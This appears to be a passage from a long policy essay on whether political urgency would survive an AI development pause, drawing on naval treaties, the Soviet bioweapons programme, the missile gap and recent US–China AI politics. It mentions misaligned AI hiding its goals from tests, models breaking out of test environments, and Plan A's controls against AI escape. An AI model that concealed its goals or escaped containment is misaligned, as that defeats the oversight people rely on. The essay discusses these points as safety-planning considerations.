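The treaties may also have helped by giving Vinson a target. "Treaty strength" was a definite number of tons that other countries had already accepted, so supporters could argue that building up to it threatened nobody. An AI agreement could similarly set a minimum for spending on alignment research or inspections. Anyone seeking more funding for this work could then point to the gap between the promise and the budget, as Vinson did.

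In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired two years later. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker agreement in 1936. It required them to tell each other about their building plans in advance, and Naval Gazing (2019) describes clauses that let them exceed its limits if a country outside the agreement did so. The carrier *Yorktown*, one of the ships funded in 1933, joined the fleet in September 1937, more than four years after it was funded.

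### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. Wright (1990) writes in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* that the precise reasons remain obscure, but suggests that the military doubted the weapons were useful and that some advisers feared a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly strengthen weaker countries. The United States destroyed its stockpile and limited its remaining research to defence.

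The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Britain's draft banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

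The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Nearly half of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Soviet scientists tried to make diseases resistant to vaccines and antibiotics. Leitenberg reports that they had tested 13 agents for use as weapons by 1990, and that at least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons within a year of an order.

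The science advanced rapidly while the ban was in force. Researchers carried out the first gene-splicing experiments in 1972, the year countries signed the convention, and the treaty did not slow the field. A country that broke the agreement could therefore build more powerful weapons as time passed, much as a country that broke an AI pause could build more powerful systems if researchers had kept improving their methods.

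Fear of the United States was only one reason for the Soviet expansion. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists promised new weapons partly to get genetic engineering accepted and funded. During an AI pause, researchers might likewise exaggerate the military value of forbidden work to get government funding.

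Soviet leaders told many of the programme's scientists that they were defending their country against an aggressive American programme, which no longer existed. The FBI and the US army had encouraged this belief by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent reported that the Americans were secretly continuing. A 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later concluded that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Even so, the case shows that suspicion can keep people working on weapons after their rival has stopped.

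### What the United States knew and what it spent

American urgency was weak for different reasons at different times.

| Period | What US officials had to go on | Spending on defence against these weapons | Main reason for weak urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972–1979 | Suspicious sites, no proof | Chemical and biological research fell to a post-war low in 1975 | They did not know |
| 1979–1989 | Evidence of an anthrax leak | The biological programme more than tripled between 1981 and 1987, from a low base | They doubted the evidence |
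| 1989–1996 | Defectors, then a Russian admission | Chemical and biological defence fell by about 30% after inflation from 1992 to 1995 | They had other priorities |

#### Ignorance in the 1970s

Before the ban, American analysts studied photographs of a Soviet test island in the Aral Sea but declined to call it a biological weapons site, partly because it didn't look like American ones. In 1975 and 1976, British newspapers reported suspicions about Soviet plants. Neither the photographs nor the newspaper reports came close to revealing the programme's real size.

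US officials also had a reason not to look harder. They thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and assumed the Soviet Union agreed. Smithson writes that a 1969 CIA assessment described the Soviet military as sceptical of such weapons. But Soviet war plans included attacking cities with smallpox and plague.

#### Doubt after Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk because somebody had failed to replace a filter, and at least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of a germ accident in October. The CIA noted rumours that month but found too little evidence to blame illegal weapons. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from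 the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

In March 1980 a US intelligence committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological warfare programme at the site. The State Department dissented, according to its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

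The Soviet government said that people had eaten contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that he found this explanation plausible. He had some good reasons for doubt, since many of the intelligence reports were second-hand and US officials had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that later investigation did not support.

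The amount of anthrax mattered because the treaty allowed small quantities for defensive research. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* put the release at up to 10 kilograms. After visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, Meselson accepted that the anthrax had come from the military site but estimated that less than a gram had escaped. The two estimates were based on the same deaths but differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

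US spending on biological defence nevertheless rose quickly in the 1980s. Reagan administration officials justified the increase by citing Soviet violations and genetic engineering, which they said had overturned the old view that these weapons were useless. This is perhaps the best historical support for the claim that an advancing technology and a suspected rival can together keep a government interested. But the administration was increasing nearly every kind of military spending, and biological defence remained a very small part of it. GAO's *Chemical Warfare*, a report by Congress's auditors, implies that the Pentagon committed about $82 million to biological defence research in 1989, or roughly 0.03% of the military budget.

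The money also did less to prepare the country than one might expect. GAO found that Congress provided about $445 million for the medical part of the programme between 1984 and 1991. Yet when the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, the army had enough anthrax vaccine for only a minority of its troops. Much of the research had focused on exotic diseases and toxins rather than on producing vaccines against familiar threats.

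#### Other priorities in the 1990s

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. President Gorbachev kept denying that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it.

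The governments making these complaints believed Pasechnik, so doubt no longer explained their inaction well. But they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification, nuclear arms cuts and the war with Iraq, and had little wish to weaken a reformer. Smithson concludes that they never applied enough political or economic pressure to close the programme.

President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to let inspectors visit military biological facilities, but talks on the visits ended in 1996 without success. Western aid helped convert many of the civilian plants. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

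Anthrax letters posted in the autumn of 2001 created far more urgency about biological defence in the United States than proof of a rival programme with 65,000 employees had. American spending on chemical and biological defence was falling in the years when Yeltsin's admission should have had the greatest effect. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and few Americans still feared a war with Russia. Biological defence became a major priority only after the letters, which killed five people. Annual funding for it at the US National Institutes of Health rose from tens of millions of dollars to about $1.5 billion in two years. The FBI eventually blamed an American government scientist for the letters.

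### Which explanation fits a paused AI race?

The permitted growth in chips would resemble Japan's cruiser building. Both governments could count the chips and specialists could explain why the totals mattered, but legislators might still prefer to spend money elsewhere. If people stopped treating the overhang as urgent, it would probably be because they had other priorities.

A secret advance would be more like Sverdlovsk. Intelligence agencies might find an unexplained computing cluster, a group of missing researchers or a suspiciously capable model. The accused government would offer an innocent explanation, and independent experts would disagree about it. Past mistakes by the agencies would make their warnings easier to dismiss, especially if the evidence was secret. Doubt about whether cheating had occurred therefore seems the most likely reason for a weak response, although a project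 that needed few chips could go undetected.

These comparisons are weaker for AI partly because the size of data centres would make complete ignorance less likely than it was in the 1970s. Smithson points out that the buildings at Stepnogorsk, a Soviet plant able to make 300 tons of anthrax in ten months, gave little sign from outside of what they contained. A large AI data centre is much harder to hide, but the naval case suggests that even full knowledge may not persuade a legislature to act.

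Nixon's advisers could believe that biological weapons were nearly worthless, but few officials could believe that about AI, which most large companies use every day. AI companies would also have a strong financial reason to remind politicians about foreign rivals, as American shipbuilders did in the 1920s. Several shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against the 1927 naval talks, and the public found out when he sued them for more money. AI companies have far more to spend, so they could keep rivalry in the news for longer, though they would mostly be asking for permission to build. Their ordinary business would also provide good cover for a forbidden project, as making medicines did for Biopreparat.

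Fast hardware growth makes delay much more dangerous than it was under the naval limits. The United States neglected its fleet for about 12 years and still had time to rebuild, because Japan also needed years to finish each large ship. In Gan's model, one year of growth in computing power cuts the time available to discover and respond to a secret advance from 12 months to less than nine. After the leak at Sverdlovsk, US intelligence agencies took 11 months to conclude that there was probably an active weapons programme, and the State Department still dissented.

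## Rivalry as a reason to restart

Governments can fear losing control of AI, and they can fear that a rival will build it first. Alignment research addresses the first fear but does very little about the second. If China is six months from superintelligence, making American models more honest doesn't change that. An official who mainly fears losing the race may even resent alignment work, because it uses chips and researchers that could be extending the lead.

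Some preparation also helps against a rival. Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead, and armies want models that follow orders. But an official could fund this work and still want to restart development as soon as possible. Suspicion of a rival could therefore keep a pause near the top of the agenda while also shortening it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and could soon destroy American bombers in a surprise attack. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, spent the next three years accusing President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

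| Source | Soviet ICBMs in about 1961 |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper columns by Joseph Alsop, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Evidence since the Cold War | About four launchers at a combat base |

The 1958 intelligence estimate described how many missiles Soviet industry could build if it tried, but nobody had seen anywhere near that many. By September 1961, satellites had photographed enough Soviet territory to settle whether the missiles existed. The United States by then had dozens of ICBMs and at least 80 missiles on submarines, which put it far ahead of the Soviet Union.

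Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap all along, partly because American spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet deployment. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights were secret, so he could not use the photographs to answer his critics. During an AI pause, a president might likewise have good intelligence that China was complying but be unable to publish it.

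The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, advised Eisenhower in November 1957 to spend about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters against radioactive fallout. Eisenhower sped up the missile programmes but turned down the national shelter programme. Kennedy later obtained about $200 million for shelters during the Berlin crisis of 1961, but Congress refused most of his request the following year.

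In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap with the Soviet Union. The administration expanded missile production anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union had begun a huge build-up of its own.

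The alarm led to some useful spending. A 1958 law funded science and language teaching. Missiles on submarines and in underground silos could survive a surprise attack, so a president had less reason to fire early in a crisis. But the new missiles also increased both countries' capacity for destruction, and learning the truth did not stop the build-up. A false alarm about a secret AI project could be even harder to correct, because a government that restarted in response might have trained a dangerous model before it discovered the mistake.

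### What DeepSeek changed

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices and cutting research ties with China. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". In April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed this in July, the same month it published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. The strategy concentrated on removing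 regulations and building data centres faster, but it also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and testing them for national security risks.

DeepSeek mostly gave officials a better argument for policies they already wanted. Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released R1. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

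*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how officials and AI companies use this argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, for example, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up domestic rules for the sake of the race.

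The argument about competition with China does not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. But the argument works well against proposals that resemble a pause. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill in March 2026, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours, according to Leicht.

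### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026, people who wanted AI to slow down also used this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

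Senior US politicians thought the country's lead in AI was too valuable to risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable, but said it was important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports for both remarks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump also opposed slowing down because of China.

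Amodei and his critics agreed that the United States should stay ahead, but disagreed about how much it could slow down while doing so. If its lead is around half a year, it can slow down alone for only months and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, so the United States probably cannot achieve it without an international agreement.

The Chinese experts Qi quoted saw both American positions as attempts to contain China. Amodei had paired the call to slow down with demands for tighter limits on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese labs that train on American models' answers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because it was getting harder to stay ahead, and predicted that none of them would slow down themselves. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said the United States always assumes other countries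 will treat it as it would treat them.

A state newspaper chooses its experts, so their remarks may not reflect what Chinese officials think in private. But the suspicion is understandable, because an American who proposes a joint slowdown while trying to cut off China's chips could look to Beijing much like someone who only wants to win. China may therefore see a slowdown as a trick because of the same measures that reassure Congress it is safe.

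Amodei's position on a full pause has also shifted, or at least become clearer. In late November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On December 6 he said the US industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable.

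He considered a general slowdown more realistic. He predicted that democracies would adopt controls that also held China back, and that China would limit its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party's rule. If he is right about the threat to the Party, China has a reason to slow down that does not depend on American pressure.

### If both governments fear losing control

Fear of a rival is a weaker reason to restart if neither country can control what it builds, because a government gains nothing from winning a race to a system that then destroys it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model to argue that self-interest could lead rival countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that the room for cooperation grows as people come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful.

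Suppose, for example, that a government values its own control of advanced AI at 100, a rival's control at 50, and a catastrophe at zero. If the countries share control, or each has an equal chance of winning, the value is 75. The risks below are invented.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the pause | 10% | 90% × 75 = 67.5 |
| It advances alone | 40% | 60% × 100 = 60 |
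| Both race | 50% | 50% × 75 = 37.5 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 40% | 60% × 50 = 30 |

Here neither government wants to cheat, even if certain to get away with it, because a hasty project is too likely to end in disaster. This holds whenever the risk of advancing alone is above 32.5%. In Gan's game that risk is 20%, and each country would rather advance while the other waits.

Even so, a government that became sure its rival was cheating would restart, since racing is worth 37.5 and waiting only 30. In this example, it would restart once it thought cheating was more likely than not. If the risk of advancing alone were 35% instead of 40%, it would restart once it put the chance of cheating above one in three. Fear of losing control removes the temptation to cheat first, but it protects the pause only while each government mostly trusts the other. Suspicion is supposed to keep a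 pause urgent, but it could also end one that both governments want to continue.

The best case for stopping first is that, if the main obstacle is each government's doubt about the other's intentions, a visible halt provides evidence that speeches cannot. A country that only wanted to win would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. This is partly why Lifland wants the United States to halt before negotiating. An actual halt would also contradict Ma's prediction that American companies would only pretend to slow down.

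With the numbers in Gan's main example, a three-month halt by the United States alone would use up about two-fifths of its lead, because copying is fastest at the start. Giving up that much of the lead helps make the signal believable, but it also means the United States could not wait long for an answer. China might also interpret the halt differently, for example as a response to voters angry about data centres or as a sign that the companies had run into technical trouble.

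### Pauses with a restart clause

Arguments about pausing AI often go wrong because people have different pauses in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. In autumn 2026, AI safety researchers had a more careful version of this argument, about companies rather than countries.

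*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the view that companies, their staff and countries must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whether or not anyone follows. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. His fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would have no lead to use if they had stopped early on their own. During the pause, they would do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence, then release a system just before a less careful company overtook them.

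Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that critics of unilateral pauses attack a weak version of the idea. In the better version, a company publicly stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes. It can also define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

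| Proposal | When development stops | What restarts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping unilaterally, as Alexander defines it | At once | Nothing planned |
| Irving's conditional pause | At once, at one company | Other companies fail to follow |
| Lifland's national pause | As soon as possible, in the United States | Talks fail and China seems determined to race |
| Amodei's condition | When China joins a verifiable freeze | Presumably, China leaving it |
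| Alexander's fallback | On the brink of superintelligence, at the leading companies | A less careful company is about to overtake them |

Every proposal except a unilateral stop makes the timing of a restart depend on what a rival does. Under Irving's plan, a company would resume if its competitors kept training, even if its alignment researchers had barely begun their work. Even Lifland, who wants to prevent dangerous AI until developers know how to build it safely, would accept a restart before then. Such clauses make it easier to begin a pause, since nobody has to promise to stay paused while a rival pulls ahead. But they also give people who want to restart the obvious argument that the rival has not done its part.

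Somebody then has to decide whether the condition has failed, which could be very hard. Suppose three months into a company's pause, one competitor has postponed a model and another has praised the pause while continuing to train. The first might have been late anyway, and the second might be about to stop. Irving points out that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence like this, which they tend not to do. So persuading a company to pause conditionally isn't necessarily easier than persuading it to pause unconditionally.

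Irving's point could make a conditional pause fail in two ways. A company might never be sure enough to stop. Or it might stop, then take every doubtful sign as proof that others were racing, because its investors and product teams would welcome that conclusion. Governments would have similar trouble, but their evidence would come partly from intelligence agencies and take longer to check.

However, meeting a restart condition doesn't always cause a restart. US law has allowed nuclear tests again since 1998, and the United States has not conducted one. But AI companies would have much stronger reasons to use such permission than weapons scientists had.

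Critics of Alexander's fallback worry that it would become the main plan. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that it amounts to openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can. Alexander replied that the first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and the second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, and accepts that extreme calls to stop could damage the fallback but expects reasonable ones to help both plans.

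Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it very unlikely that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Grace means this to reassure people who fear a pause might never end. The argument also suggests that those planning a pause have less reason to worry about restarting development than about keeping it paused.

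### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers told a random half of participants about competition with China, then asked everyone whether they supported slowing or pausing AI. No such experiment appears to have been published. Such an experiment would need roughly 1,500 people in each half to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in support.

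The closest substitute is an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. It asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, though half of voters still preferred limits. The published summary gives no sample size for this result. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from people guessing what the pollster wanted or thinking about the question for longer.

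In other surveys, people choose between caution and competition. Their answers can show which one they prefer, but not whether hearing about China changed their minds.

- In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, and two in ten wanted to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*).
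- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.
- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with a similar result, although a campaign by artists who want stricter AI rules paid for it.

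The questions may overstate support for caution, since few people will say they oppose being careful. They are also about rules and speed in general, and a voter who wants stricter rules might feel differently about a complete stop while Chinese companies carried on.

Americans also seem to care less about the race than their leaders do. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In June, 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

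Most people in the Pew survey also thought China was more advanced than the United States in AI, while government testers found that the best Chinese models were about half a year behind. As with the missile gap, many people believe a rival is ahead when it is probably behind. So far this belief has not made most Americans want to develop AI faster. But they answered while American companies were releasing new models every few months. They might answer differently if those companies had stopped and a newspaper reported a secret training run in China.

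## What urgency would prepare for

Suppose a pause has lasted several years, and everyone expects the first model trained after it to be far more capable than any in use. A government worried about that jump could pay for preparation, such as alignment research, better safety tests and defences against misuse. An AI company expecting the same jump could get ready to restart quickly, since whoever trains the new model first may profit most. It would secure chips, finish designs for its next model and keep its research staff together.

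A larger overhang strengthens both motives, because it makes a careless restart more dangerous and a fast one more valuable. So even if a paused race stayed urgent, much of the money might go into preparing to restart. Some work would serve both purposes. For example, if researchers learned to predict a large model's behaviour from small training runs, safety teams could use the predictions to plan their tests and companies could use them to choose their next design.

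### Who would pay

A company can stay ready to resume training cheaply because most of what it needs also earns money during the pause. Chips that serve customers can switch to training when the pause ends, and the engineers who will build the next model can improve existing products until then. US readiness to resume nuclear testing declined for decades, but nuclear test crews had no commercial work in the meantime. A government that feared a rival's secret advance might also pay for readiness, since restarting faster would give it more time to respond.

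Alignment research has fewer natural funders. A company will pay to stop its current models from deleting customers' files, but it has less reason to study failures that might appear only in models it isn't allowed to train. If it publishes what it learns, as Plan A would require, its competitors benefit without paying. Most of the money would therefore have to come from governments, charities, or companies required by law to spend it. Governments have one selfish reason to require this spending, since matched safety research can make an agreement last longer.

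*A short summary of AI 2040* lists underfunded alignment research among the ways Plan A could fail. It criticises the plan's limited discussion of incentives for safety research, given that the plan succeeds only if somebody solves alignment.

### Whether safety research can use the time

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers improve AI systems by watching how they behave, correcting them and watching again. During a pause they could test their ideas only on existing models, which at the time meant GPT-4 or weaker, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well.

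Belrose's main evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and Belrose thinks little of this helped with the models that came later. Belrose also argued that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so stopping one would hold back the other, and that an overhang would leave researchers little time to find and fix faults in the first models after the pause.

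Kokotajlo disagrees about how much researchers learn from watching models. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that a capable model with bad goals might realise they were bad and hide them until it no longer needed to. Tests would then look fine until it was too late. Fast feedback lets researchers fix the failures they can see, but finding hidden ones may take slow work on how models function internally.

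Other people want a pause because they trust the theoretical work that Belrose dismisses. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic said that this kind of research doesn't need large amounts of computing power, and that the world would be safer with less of it. Kokotajlo replied that with more time, people could also prepare in other ways, such as by developing lie detectors for AI and monitoring that protects privacy. Work on institutions and security doesn't need new frontier models.

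Belrose's comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now. A pause today would leave researchers with models that can break out of a test environment and hack another company, so they would have plenty of bad behaviour to study. But they would learn less and less from the same models, and some problems may appear only in more capable ones.

#### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists. Before then, researchers can study only its predecessors and guess which techniques will carry over. Afterwards they can study the system itself in confinement, and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then several years at roughly the pace from before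 the system existed, after which progress becomes very slow.

Bostrom's simplest model shows why the pace matters. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and might live for 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to wait is

t* = ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

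Here p₀ is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly risk of death is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is optimal in the model.

| Reduction in risk each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
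| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and research reduces it by 10% a year before the system exists and by 50% a year afterwards. A three-year pause before the system exists lowers the risk to about 36%, and one afterwards lowers it to about 6%. Under more realistic assumptions, the best policy in Bostrom's models is often to reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

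Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to counting only people alive today. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another said the model leaves out things people want, such as the world not ending. Bostrom replied that this moral view was only one part of a more complicated one.

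These objections affect how long people should be willing to wait, but not when research goes fastest. Bostrom's claim about research is plausible, but it is an assumption in the models, not a finding. A late pause also has a practical problem because the dangerous system already exists. Someone could steal it, and its owner would be under great pressure to use it. A company that paused alone could pause only for as long as its lead lasted.

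#### How a badly run pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would directly damage preparation:

- The pause comes too early. People decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more.
- Companies spend their effort on paperwork that reduces no real risk, and this crowds out useful safety work.
- An exemption for national security moves AI into military projects, where outsiders see less and alignment work may be less competent.
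- AI companies unite against the campaign and cut the funding and influence of safety researchers.
- The overhang makes AI advance explosively when the pause ends, and people have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may find the immediate risk too frightening and postpone it again. They would then never build the next system because they were too worried, which is the opposite of losing interest. But he thinks even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring in money for safety research, as a more widely accepted alternative.

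PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, warns that one can backfire if governments implement it badly. The group would also never allow anyone to train superintelligence if alignment proved unsolvable, so it would not consider every permanent ban a failure.

### Plan A's five pause years

Plan A partly follows Bostrom's advice, because its long pause begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Researchers would then have powerful systems to study and work with, but not the superintelligence they ultimately need to align.

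The first step would be to make sure the expert-level AIs could not escape. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would also create some misaligned AIs, under tight control, to study how they behave.

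The next task would be to make the AIs honest enough to trust with research, by studying their internal workings, improving their training data and redesigning how they learn. Vast numbers of them would then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. Ideally, they would replace today's models with a design whose properties people could prove. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely under the plan.

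Plan A calls for preparing for more than alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is also meant to give governments time to deal with job losses and with AI power concentrated in a few companies and countries.

The chips that run all these AI researchers could also be used in a race to build more powerful AI. Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares them to dry tinder that a city piles up to study an approaching fire. Thomas Larsen, another of the plan's authors, concludes that building the data centres is a good idea only if fast scaling has large benefits, inspectors can reliably check what the chips are doing, and the countries can reliably destroy the new chips if the deal ends.

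#### What the plan assumes about politics

Plan A does not predict that a growing overhang will keep politicians committed. It predicts that treaties will eventually fail, and notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years. It argues that even a well-run complete halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. This is a large part of why it proposes using the time quickly.

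For the years in between, the scenario assumes that American leaders make good decisions, while other countries behave realistically. Astral Codex Ten asks where the political will would come from and calls the authors' answer an "excuse". The authors hope that AI forecasters will earn people's trust and convince voters and politicians that good policies will work. But that requires trustworthy AI fairly early, and a politician who disliked a forecast could still ignore it.

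Money might hold the coalition together better. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and under Plan A every American would receive a share of the growth. The payment would start at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reach $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People might well support a system that paid them this much, even if they never thought about alignment. The authors give Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

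### How the exit rule steers effort

The rule for ending a pause also affects what people do while it lasts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) compares possible rules for an agreement that limits training compute. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign it, that some countries with weaker AI industries stay out, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips.

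The table gives Finke's grades for how well each rule tracks the real risk and how easily countries could verify that someone had met it. The last column lists the behaviour each rule would probably encourage.

| Rule for ending the pause | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Behaviour it encourages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Getting ready for the date and lobbying before it |
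| Progress in safety, as judged by experts | High | Medium | Safety research, and trying to impress the experts |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | Watching rivals and staying ready to restart |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Preventing incidents, hiding them, or staging them to prolong the pause |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Holding out for concessions before joining |

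A fixed end date is simple and has many precedents. But developers who expect the pause to end on schedule can spend it preparing to go faster afterwards, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal decision knows when it will be made.

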